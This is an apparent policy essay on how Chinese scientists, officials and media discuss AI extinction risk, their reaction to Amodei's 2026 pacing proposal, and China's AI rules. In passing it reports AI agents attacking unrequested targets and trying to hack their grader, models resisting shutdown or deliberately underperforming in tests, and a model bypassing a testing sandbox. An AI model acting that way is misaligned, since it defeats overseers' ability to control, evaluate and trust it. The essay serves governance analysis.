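Yao has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). He thought the destruction could come from the machine's nature or from malicious people. Xi spoke at the same annual conference two years later and said nothing as stark.

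Yao is also a founder of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that he and his colleague Zhang Yaqin signed the fifth meeting's statement. The statement is mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons but mentions loss of control over AI among future challenges. Chinese university presidents are usually Party officials, so Tsinghua would be unlikely to have publicised the event if the subject were forbidden.

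Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, also signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. He sounded much more cheerful in an interview for a Chinese business channel, reported by the World Internet Conference (2026), where he predicted that in about ten years people might work two days a week without losing pay, and that robots could outnumber humans. He can hold both views without contradiction, but he chose to discuss the wealth AI could bring when speaking to a Chinese business audience.

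In a People's Daily interview published at the end of July 2026 and translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue Lan sorted AI's risks into malicious use, loss of control and disruption of society. He called loss of control the most concerning and said it had already begun to emerge. He added that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause.

When the interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly. He described AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers, so nobody can know how capable it will become, and said people must avoid reaching that stage.

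Xue also drew an unusual lesson from China's history of backwardness. He agreed that the Chinese fear falling behind, but pointed out that Europeans and Americans remember how painful earlier industrial revolutions were. Technologies from those revolutions reached China only after they had matured. Now that China is among the leaders in AI, it has to find the way forward itself. On this account, catching up has exposed China to a danger that latecomers escape. Xue combined the warning with praise for Xi's foresight and the Party's readiness to learn, so a reader loyal to the Party would have found little to object to.

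Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects remarks by three more scientists, mostly from Chinese-language talks and articles:

- **Zhang Bo**, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, has said that "if the intelligence of machines surpasses ours, we will lose control over them". He thinks intelligence and obedience conflict, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of neural networks while these were still rudimentary, by which he meant that such systems were unreliable and hard to explain. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the problem.
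- **Huang Tiejun** chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he hoped that a machine "superbrain" would carry evolution further, though he was unsure whether people would meet angels or devils. He signed the same 2023 pause letter as Zeng. By mid-2025 he preferred stronger defences to slower progress, and said that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp when they could build a better shield. (The Chinese word for "contradiction", 矛盾, is made of the characters for spear and shield.)
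- **Zhou Bowen**, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, making a 45-degree line on a graph. Unlike the Party's formula of coordinating development and security, Zhou's law sets a ratio between the two. Taken strictly, it would oblige a developer to slow down whenever safety fell behind.

Of the three, Zhang Bo's views are closest to Zeng's and Yao's, while Zhou's remarks are about the balance of research rather than extinction. Logogram argues that such statements are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, since most of the speakers' audiences were entirely Chinese and nobody promoted the talks abroad. It also suggests that some experts may comment on AI safety partly to join a global class of far-sighted technologists. Diplomacy may still explain why the government uses this language, but it doesn't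 explain well why experts use it when lecturing to Chinese engineers in Chinese.

### Scientists who disagree

Other Chinese experts think the danger is exaggerated or worry about lesser risks. Wenhui Bao printed the views of Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, next to its interview with Zeng. Liang said that humanity had dealt with risky new technologies countless times. He gave the example of carmakers, who fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale and were still adding safety devices such as airbags a century later. He admitted that AI was developing much faster than earlier technologies, but expected people to look back and see clearly that it was a tool.

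Qi Guojun of Westlake University was more dismissive in China Daily's *Openness and cooperation key for AI development* (2025). He said that the idea of AI becoming self-aware belonged largely to science fiction and that AI's problems resembled those of earlier technologies, such as internet piracy. Drawing on internet economics rather than Marxism, he argued that AI companies would succeed through speed and openness because faster companies attract more users and data.

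Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is harder to classify. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), Wu described large models as statistical systems that lack a genuine understanding of the physical world, and did not discuss superintelligence. But Wu also warned that agents might exceed their authority and act without human approval. Wu proposed limiting agents' permissions, recording all their actions, and extending trust gradually, starting with low-risk tasks. These measures address product defects, but they would also be useful to someone who shared Zeng's fears.

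State newspapers have printed both sides of the argument. The two sides disagree about whether superintelligence is realistic and whether past technologies are a good guide to it, but neither accuses the other of departing from Marxism.

### Officials and company heads

China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, spoke after Zeng at the 2023 Security Council meeting and thanked him for his insights, but did not repeat his warning about extinction. Zhang called AI a "double-edged sword" whose effects depend on how people use and regulate it. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he asked countries to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" and to keep the ability to press a stop button.

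His caution seems to have had little to do with Marxism, since diplomats from very different political systems also left the strongest claims to the scientists that morning. The British, Japanese and Emirati ministers did not mention extinction either. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of "existential risks" but attributed the warning to AI's creators, and Mozambique's deputy foreign minister wanted a treaty if credible evidence of such a risk emerged.

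Chinese officials have become more specific since then. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 published the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which MIRI quotes. The framework says that AI has begun to show "recursive self-improvement" and that people should watch for signs that it might evolve beyond human control. It also lists disobedience and deception among the risks of models, and covers industry reports of systems that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly in tests.

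Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, went slightly further in China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026). Li said that without proper constraints AI could evolve into a silicon-based intelligence superior to people, and that it "should not develop beyond the boundaries of a tool". Like Wen Ping in *Qiushi*, Li treated keeping AI a tool as a goal that people might fail to achieve.

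Heads of Chinese AI companies have said the least about extinction risk. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, lists a Peng Zhang among the company executives who signed. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has the same name, though the institute's announcement does not mention Zhipu. Zhipu also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. Signatories promise to decide in advance which risks would require them to act, but they do not have to say that their products might kill everyone. Executives seeking customers and state support have good reason not to say so.

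The table gives the strongest wording from each kind of speaker.

| Speaker | Chinese press and documents | Conferences in China | Forums abroad | International statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | "Technology out of control" (Xi, *Qiushi*, 2026) | "Loss of control" (Xi, Shanghai, 2026) | "Gray rhino" (Ding, Davos, 2025) | No clear example |
| Officials | AI that may exceed human control (TC260, 2026) | "Extreme loss of control" (Wang Lihong, 2026) | "Risks beyond human control" (Zhang Jun, UN, 2023) | "Catastrophic" harm (Bletchley Declaration, 2023) |
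| State scientists | Ruin beyond recovery (Zeng, People's Daily, 2026) | "Eliminated" (Yao, Shanghai, 2024) | "Human extinction" (Zeng, UN, 2023) | "Risk of extinction from AI" (Zeng and others, 2023) |
| Company heads | No clear example | No clear example | No clear example | Opposition to superintelligence (Peng Zhang, 2025) |

How openly people in China discuss extinction risk depends more on their position than on where they speak. Leaders are no more explicit in Davos than in Shanghai, while Yao spoke in China about the end of humanity. This pattern fits a rule against predicting extinction on behalf of the Party or the state better than it fits a ban on the idea itself, which would have silenced the scientists too. The Security Council debate suggests that many governments follow a similar rule.

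### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In 2025 some of these scientists gained a joint platform whose documents use the term "existential risks". Britain and the United States had announced government institutes for AI safety in November 2023, and several Chinese experts wanted an equivalent. Singer and colleagues found the first public sign of this at a Beijing conference in June 2024, where Chinese panellists responded warmly to the idea. In July the Central Committee called for an AI safety oversight system, which some took as encouragement.

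Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. At the UN in September, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The network debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, described it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes and said it had government support.

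The association's founders brought existing institutions together instead of creating a new agency. The members include Tsinghua, Huang's academy, Zhou's laboratory and two bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer and colleagues think this spared the government from having to favor one of them. As of June 2025 the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own and did not test models, though some of its members did. It mainly represented China abroad.

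The English name of the China AI Safety and Development Association reverses the order of its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which puts development first. Singer and colleagues trace the pairing to the Party's demand for equal emphasis on development and security, which also appears in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. They suggest that the founders reversed the order to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. One member, which is under the industry ministry and has little connection with AI, may be there to represent development interests.

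The pairing let the founders present catastrophic risk as part of an approved policy. In a document they handed out in Paris, they called for early warning of AI systems that might bring "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version uses 生存性风险, "risks to survival", so the translators did not add the idea for foreign readers. But the association produced the document for an international event, and its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

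### MIRI's list

MIRI's memo is the most convenient collection of Chinese statements on extreme AI risk, but MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and its case is stronger if Americans believe China would agree to a halt. The memo's title refers to "promising signals", and the memo omits Qi's scepticism and Zhang Yaqin's two-day week. It also puts Xi, ambassadors and scientists in a single list and leaves out Zeng's statement that he was giving a personal view, which can make his talk of extinction seem like Chinese policy.

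In July 2026, MIRI's list introduced Xi's Shanghai speech as a warning "that AI could escape human control". In the October version, MIRI dropped that interpretation and kept only Xi's words, which are more ambiguous. MIRI also corrected the date of the association's founding from June to February 2025. The quotations are useful evidence of what individuals have said, but not of how common their views are.

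### Censorship and penalties

Chinese regulators remove a great deal of online content about AI or made with it. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports a campaign that deleted more than 5.61 million items and took action against over 49,000 accounts. It targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms children. Xinhua does not mention anyone punished for warning about AI itself. Regulators in Shanghai published materials explaining AI's risks to the public.

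State media also print foreigners' predictions of extinction. In September 2026 Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The headline, as translated by Cowhig, called this a "doomsday warning". Its publication suggests that censors aren't trying to keep the idea from Chinese readers, though a warning about an American company's technology is also easy for a Chinese newspaper to print.

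The regulator has broad powers that it could use against alarming talk about AI. In September 2025 it began a two-month campaign against content that amplifies "pessimistic and negative sentiments", according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025). The examples in circulation concerned family quarrels, relations between men and women, and bad bosses. A shorter campaign in February 2026 targeted both AI misuse and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments", as Jiang (2026) reported in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*. An official could easily classify a post about human extinction as such incitement.

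None of these reports describes a penalty for warning that AI could cause extinction, and the best-known people to give such warnings seem to have kept their positions. Yao was still a dean at Tsinghua two years after his speech in Shanghai, and People's Daily sought out Zeng after he signed a call for a pause. This is fairly good evidence that an eminent scientist can raise the subject safely.

These scientists' public warnings are much weaker evidence of what anyone else can say. Chinese censors do not publish a full list of what they delete, editors can cut a sentence before it reaches print, and people who expect trouble may keep quiet. The scientists also avoided the most sensitive version of the claim, that the Party's own AI programme might kill everyone. Yao and Zeng spoke about humanity as a whole, and Xue praised the Party's foresight in the same interview. A blogger who made that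 claim would be a much harder test of what the censors allow.

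## Beijing's answer to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

Chinese officials can warn about losing control of AI without giving anything up. Slowing its development would be a real sacrifice for a party that teaches that backward countries get beaten, so a proposal to slow down is a harder test of how seriously they take the danger. In September 2026, the head of an American AI company proposed a slowdown, and Beijing dismissed the proposal within two days. But he had also asked the United States to keep advanced chips from China, so it is hard to know whether Beijing was rejecting the slowdown, the chip restrictions, or both.

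### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Since about that summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader scoring their performance. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

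Amodei called his proposal "pacing" and distinguished it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each company, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

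Amodei wrote in the essay that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

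In Amodei's reasoning, these demands depend on each other. American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because otherwise a Chinese company would overtake them. Chip controls protect that lead and so give the companies more time to be careful. From Beijing's perspective, American caution therefore depends on China staying behind.

Two of Amodei's main rivals supported him. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps.

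### The replies

In an editorial on 13 September, Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the newspaper thought the true aim was to curb China's AI development, so its objection was to American self-interest.

When a reporter asked about the essay on Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) adds that he asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive development". Guo appealed to shared governance and hinted that every country has a right to develop. He did not discuss whether AI was becoming dangerous or whether slowing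 it down would help.

It is less clear whether the commerce ministry responded to Amodei's essay. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Associated Press describes only the ministry's reply to a different document, a warning from American security agencies that Chinese developers were distilling American models. In that reply, the ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly". The ministry objected to American dominance in both remarks, which were so similar and came so close together that it may have been answering the security agencies rather than Amodei.

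Chinese newspapers developed these arguments over the next several days. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models. China Daily criticised Americans for treating AI as an "existential, winner-take-all contest", where "existential" refers to rivalry between countries rather than extinction.

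By 18 September, Global Times had turned to the companies' commercial motives. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026) accepted that AI raises "legitimate safety concerns" that require global discussion. But its reporters noted that the companies calling for a slowdown were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. They concluded that the executives wanted to keep their hold on the market.

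Chinese officials answered the calls for a slowdown without using Premier Li Qiang's slogan that failure to develop is the biggest insecurity, although it would have been an obvious reply. Guo's phrase about inclusive development came closest, but he was asking for other countries to share in AI and did not claim that speed was a duty.

### Which demand Beijing rejected

Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that from Beijing's perspective the obvious question is what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. A government that opposed chip controls would have had good reason to denounce the essay, whether it welcomed or opposed a slowdown.

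In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) conclude that the pushback was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and only lightly about pacing. They think this was predictable because the Party will always answer an attack on itself before discussing a policy proposal that comes with the attack.

In June and July 2026, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. Some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but officials did not respond. They reacted only in September, to an essay that also called for holding China back. This suggests that the demand for restrictions on China provoked them. But the September essay was also bigger news, and it came less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, when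 officials had more reason to speak. Their silence in the summer doesn't show that they would have agreed to a slowdown.

Global Times' treatment of Amodei's American opponents is more revealing. Qi Xijia (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported on Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who had said that the United States could not stop developing AI without losing its edge over China. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed said that both American camps wanted to contain China. If Global Times objects equally to Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to, then the speed of development is probably not its main complaint. (It is also possible that a nationalist newspaper would have found fault with any American position.)

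Xinhua's English report supports the opposite reading. It introduces Guo's words as a response to laboratory heads who had called for slowing AI, and it leaves out chips and China. Anyone who read only that report would think the foreign ministry had called the slowdown itself fear-mongering. Guo's complaint about "confrontation" makes much more sense as an answer to the essay's passages on China, but the ministry did not say which part of the essay he meant.

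A cleaner test would be a proposal for both countries to slow down equally and verifiably, with no new restrictions on China. An offer to relax chip controls in return for a slowdown would create the opposite problem, since Beijing might accept it just to get the chips. Sheehan (2026) warned against that bargain in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, two months before Amodei's essay. He argued that a government will not do serious safety work as a half-hearted concession to a rival, and that American negotiators should walk away if Chinese officials want only such a trade.

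### Chinese interest in slowing down

Sheehan and Zhuang distinguish between rejecting a slowdown and being sceptical about one, and find mostly scepticism outside the government. Chinese technology and business media mainly reported what American executives had proposed and how the camps disagreed. Many sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, while others doubted that anyone could make pacing work. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Americans reacted in much the same way.

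Some influential people in Chinese AI policy went further, telling Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly concerned about the most advanced systems and interested in pacing as one possible response. Outsiders cannot check who they were or how far they would go, and Chinese experts who talk to an American institute may be more receptive to American ideas than their colleagues. Still, their interest fits what others have said under their own names. Zeng Yi told People's Daily in January that it was better to slow down slightly, and Xue Lan told the same newspaper in July that people must avoid reaching the stage where AI improves itself without human engineers.

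Executives at Chinese AI companies seem to be aiming for AI that improves itself. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI to match human abilities but do not yet expect superintelligence. If so, they may see self-improvement as an ordinary way to save labour, and a slowdown as a large sacrifice to avoid an unlikely danger.

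The gap between the two countries' models also affects how much China would lose by slowing down. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a measure in Stanford University's AI Index. The July article argues that a country in that position would not typically agree to slow down. An equal slowdown would preserve the American lead just as China was about to close it. But a small gap also gives China a reason for caution, because it can no longer wait for a technology to mature elsewhere, as Xue's history lesson implies.

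### The meetings between Trump and Xi

While Chinese newspapers were attacking the proposed slowdown, the Chinese and US governments were preparing to discuss AI. MIRI notes that Xi and President Joe Biden had already publicly agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. Tsinghua's CISS gives the same account of the result. Sheehan thought binding agreements were probably out of reach and hoped for a more modest approach he called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own reasons, and the two would exchange warnings and ways to test models for dangerous abilities.

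Neither government seemed interested in a slowdown before their leaders met again that September. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that both leaders had rejected the idea. Trump had written that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The article's evidence for Xi's view is weaker, because it relies on Guo's remark about fear-mongering, and a spokesperson's answer at a press briefing does not show that Xi himself had made a decision.

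Xi made a state visit to Washington on 24 and 25 September. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei later described one of the results as a hotline for reporting incidents. The governments also planned another session of their AI dialogue for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A hotline would help if an AI system escaped in one country and began attacking computers in the other, but it would not slow AI development.

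The two governments described some of the talks differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The ministry confirmed that the leaders had held "in-depth discussions" on AI. Xinhua's account of their closing conversation over tea, published by People's Daily Online as *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), covers trade and the future of the relationship but does not mention AI.

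Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs. China's brief official account adds little, so it is unclear whether they reached a detailed agreement or hardly any.

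Guo's remark and the Washington agreement, which were less than two weeks apart, are consistent because on both occasions Chinese officials offered to talk about AI with the Americans as equals. Global Times had taken the same position on the evening of Guo's briefing. Chen Qingrui (2026) argued there, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that declaring a winner would not remove the shared risks of AI.

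### The November texts

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He praised the new hotline, but still wanted Washington to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also rejected a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. The call for coordination was therefore still joined to export controls, as it had been in September, and a Chinese reply to the new essay would be as hard to interpret as the replies to the old one.

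*Qiushi* published a more important text on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The English term usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people, but some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

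The November text differs sharply from Wen Ping's essay in the same journal four months earlier. Wen Ping treated AI as stored human labour that gains power only when people give up theirs, whereas in the November text the danger comes from the machine's own goals. But the November text does not call for slower development, and jacquesthibs cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

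### Implications for the four views

The *Qiushi* warning is much stronger evidence against the view that doctrine leaves no place for existential concern than the September replies are for it. If that view were right, officials would avoid the idea, but the Party's main theory journal has now printed it and named AI itself as the cause. A speech by Xi or a Central Committee document would still be stronger evidence. Nothing Beijing did between September and November contradicts a weaker version of the view, in which officials may describe the danger but may not conclude that China should develop AI more slowly. The confused test in September does not confirm this version either.

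People who think the doctrine leaves room for concern about existential risk can cite the same article and the form of Amodei's proposal. He wanted AI to advance at a rate that lets safety keep up, which is close to what the Party means by coordinating development and security. Zhou Bowen's "45-degree" law, which calls for safety and capability to improve at the same rate, is even closer to his proposal. Chinese officials could have called pacing a Chinese idea and asked the Americans to drop the chip controls. Instead, they attacked Amodei's motives, so doctrine allowing an argument is weak evidence that officials will use it.

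Global Times attacked companies that seek safety rules while preparing to sell shares, using profit to explain why their executives talk about AI's dangers. This differs from the Marxist argument of Wang Shuixing and Lan Yang, who use profit to explain the dangers themselves. Sheehan and Zhuang found similar scepticism about companies in the United States, where it doesn't depend on Marxism. The *Qiushi* text counts more directly against the argument that AI's dangers come from capital, since an AI with goals of its own could threaten people under any system of ownership.

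China's interests best explain the September replies. Officials and newspapers objected to losing chips, markets and a say in global rules, and Trump, who is not a Marxist, was just as dismissive of a slowdown. The minister of state security had called for faster work on AI risks that same weekend, so Beijing could oppose Amodei's plan and still take the danger seriously. The *Qiushi* warning is harder to explain by interests alone. It may have been timed to prepare Party members for an agreement with Trump on guardrails. But *Qiushi* is written for Chinese officials, and if Beijing had only wanted to reassure Americans, it would not have needed to tell its own officials that AI might threaten human survival.

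## Whether the safety language binds developers

A warning in *Qiushi* that AI might threaten human survival may not change how any company builds its models. Its effect depends on what developers must do and who can punish them if they don't. So far, the duties that carry penalties mostly concern forbidden content, personal data and attacks on computer networks. Officials mention loss of control mainly in documents that encourage companies to study the problem or plan for it.

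The table lists the main instruments, roughly in order of legal force.

| Instrument | What a developer must do | Who checks | Penalty | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Protect networks, keep logs, fix and report defects | Internet regulator, police, telecoms authorities | Fines of up to 10 million yuan | Attacks, data leaks, forbidden content |
| Emergency planning under the same law | Write incident plans, activate them and report | The same agencies | Fines under the law | Attacks and system failures |
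| Rules on generative AI (2023) and labelling (2025) | Assess and register public services; label AI content | Internet regulator and other agencies | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | Content |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | File, test and recall agents in sensitive sectors; assess their own agents elsewhere | Internet regulator, sector regulators, platforms | Recall; a poor credit rating | Misuse and faults, including loss of control |
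| Technical standards | Meet the mandatory ones | Testing bodies, sometimes hired by the developer | Through the law, if mandatory | Mostly content and security |
| Five-Year Plan, 2026 to 2030 | Nothing directly | Ministries carry it out | None | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy |
| General AI law | Nothing yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Binding law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article on AI. In CSET's English text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, building training data and computing power, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. These commitments all fall on the state, so the article imposes no duties on developers. Article 3 puts the Party's formula about coordinating development and security into law, but only as a principle.

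The law applies to AI companies because they run networks and sell network services. They must put someone in charge of security, guard against intrusion and keep logs for at least six months. A provider that discovers a security defect or "other risks" in its product must fix it immediately, tell users and report it to the authorities.

The amendment also raised the fines. According to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), operators of critical infrastructure now face fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) if their failures have especially grave consequences. Other operators face fines of up to 2 million yuan for failures with grave consequences, such as a large data leak.

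If an AI agent broke out of a Chinese company's test environment and damaged another company's servers, regulators could probably punish the developer for failing to secure its network or report a defect. But they would act only after the damage, and neither duty requires a developer to find out beforehand whether an agent would try to escape. A large company could also easily afford the fine.

The 2023 rules on generative AI do apply before release. A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. The exemption makes sense for controlling content, since the public never sees what an unreleased model writes. But it leaves a gap for loss of control, because a model can escape during testing. The incidents that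 Wang Lihong of the internet regulator described in September 2026 happened during safety evaluations.

### The Five-Year Plan and emergencies

China published its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The planners called for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for managing risk throughout an AI system's life. The only specific risks they named were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

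They also called for "exploring pathways" towards AGI, though the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean AI for general use.

The plan influences budgets and what ministries work on, but a developer cannot breach it. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the draft called for the responsibilities of developers, operators and users to be "further defined". The planners evidently thought existing rules left these responsibilities unclear.

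The plan's call for early warning and emergency response repeats what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025. A company's clearest duty comes from Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to have a response plan for viruses, intrusions and similar incidents. Such a plan would help if an AI agent behaved like a hacker on the company's own network, but it would help less once the agent had copied itself to computers abroad, where the company has no authority.

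The national emergency plan that Brian Tse cites lists AI safety, but someone still has to prepare the response. In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called in People's Daily for an AI emergency system involving several ministries and regular drills, according to AI Safety in China. His proposal suggests that the arrangements at the time were inadequate.

### The guidelines on AI agents

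The guidelines that three agencies issued on 8 May 2026 come closest to regulating loss of control. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that AI agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and 行为失控 (behaviour that gets out of control).

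Under the guidelines, which Geopolitechs translates in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, developers should distinguish between decisions only the user can make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions an agent can make alone. Users keep the final say over what an agent does by itself. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide where companies may use agents and can require them to file details, run tests and recall products. For entertainment and office work, regulators rely mostly on companies' self-assessments and on the platforms that distribute agents.

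This division depends largely on where people use an agent, which is a poor guide to whether they could lose control of it. The same model might fill in expense forms at a company and manage equipment at a power station. If it can find flaws in software and copy itself, it can do so from either place, yet the office version gets lighter supervision. The guidelines also mention an agent's "potential impacts", so regulators could treat an unusually capable office agent more strictly.

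Some of the wording is also weaker than news reports suggest. AsiaOne reports that developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. In Sinocism's side-by-side Chinese and English text, that sentence appears among goals for research on software tools, in a chapter on strengthening the industry's foundations. Its term is 非合规行为, "non-compliant behaviour", which would cover an agent that published forbidden political content as well as one that resisted being switched off. The passage on "loss of operational control" similarly calls for research into security technology and for exploring a way to evaluate agents.

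According to Geopolitechs, one reason for the mild wording is that many Chinese experts think American scenarios of agents gathering resources assume unlimited money and permissions. In practice, these experts believe, people can cap an agent's computing power, limit its spending and shut it down. These limits work only if the agent cannot get round them. In August 2026, according to AsiaOne, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The incident makes confidence in such limits harder to justify, including for Chinese models, though it does not mean Kimi K3 could have kept running outside the test.

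### Technical standards

Standards turn general duties into requirements that engineers can test. Most are voluntary, but Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards. Officials can therefore create a binding duty without a new law by making a standard mandatory. The agent guidelines support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security.

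Colville found that the standards in force for generative AI deal heavily with content. China also writes standards for other countries to use. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 cover common subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The market regulator has also worked with other countries on a guideline for generative AI, citing deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models (corrupting them with bad data). The total is evidence of China's influence over standards but provides little information about human control.

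A standard for grading AI risks could matter more. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 invited organisations to help draft such a standard ten days after it released version 2.0 of the safety framework. The framework grades a system by its level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Because intelligence counts separately, an exceptionally capable model could receive a high grade even if people used it only for office work. Other rules would then have to set out what its developer must do.

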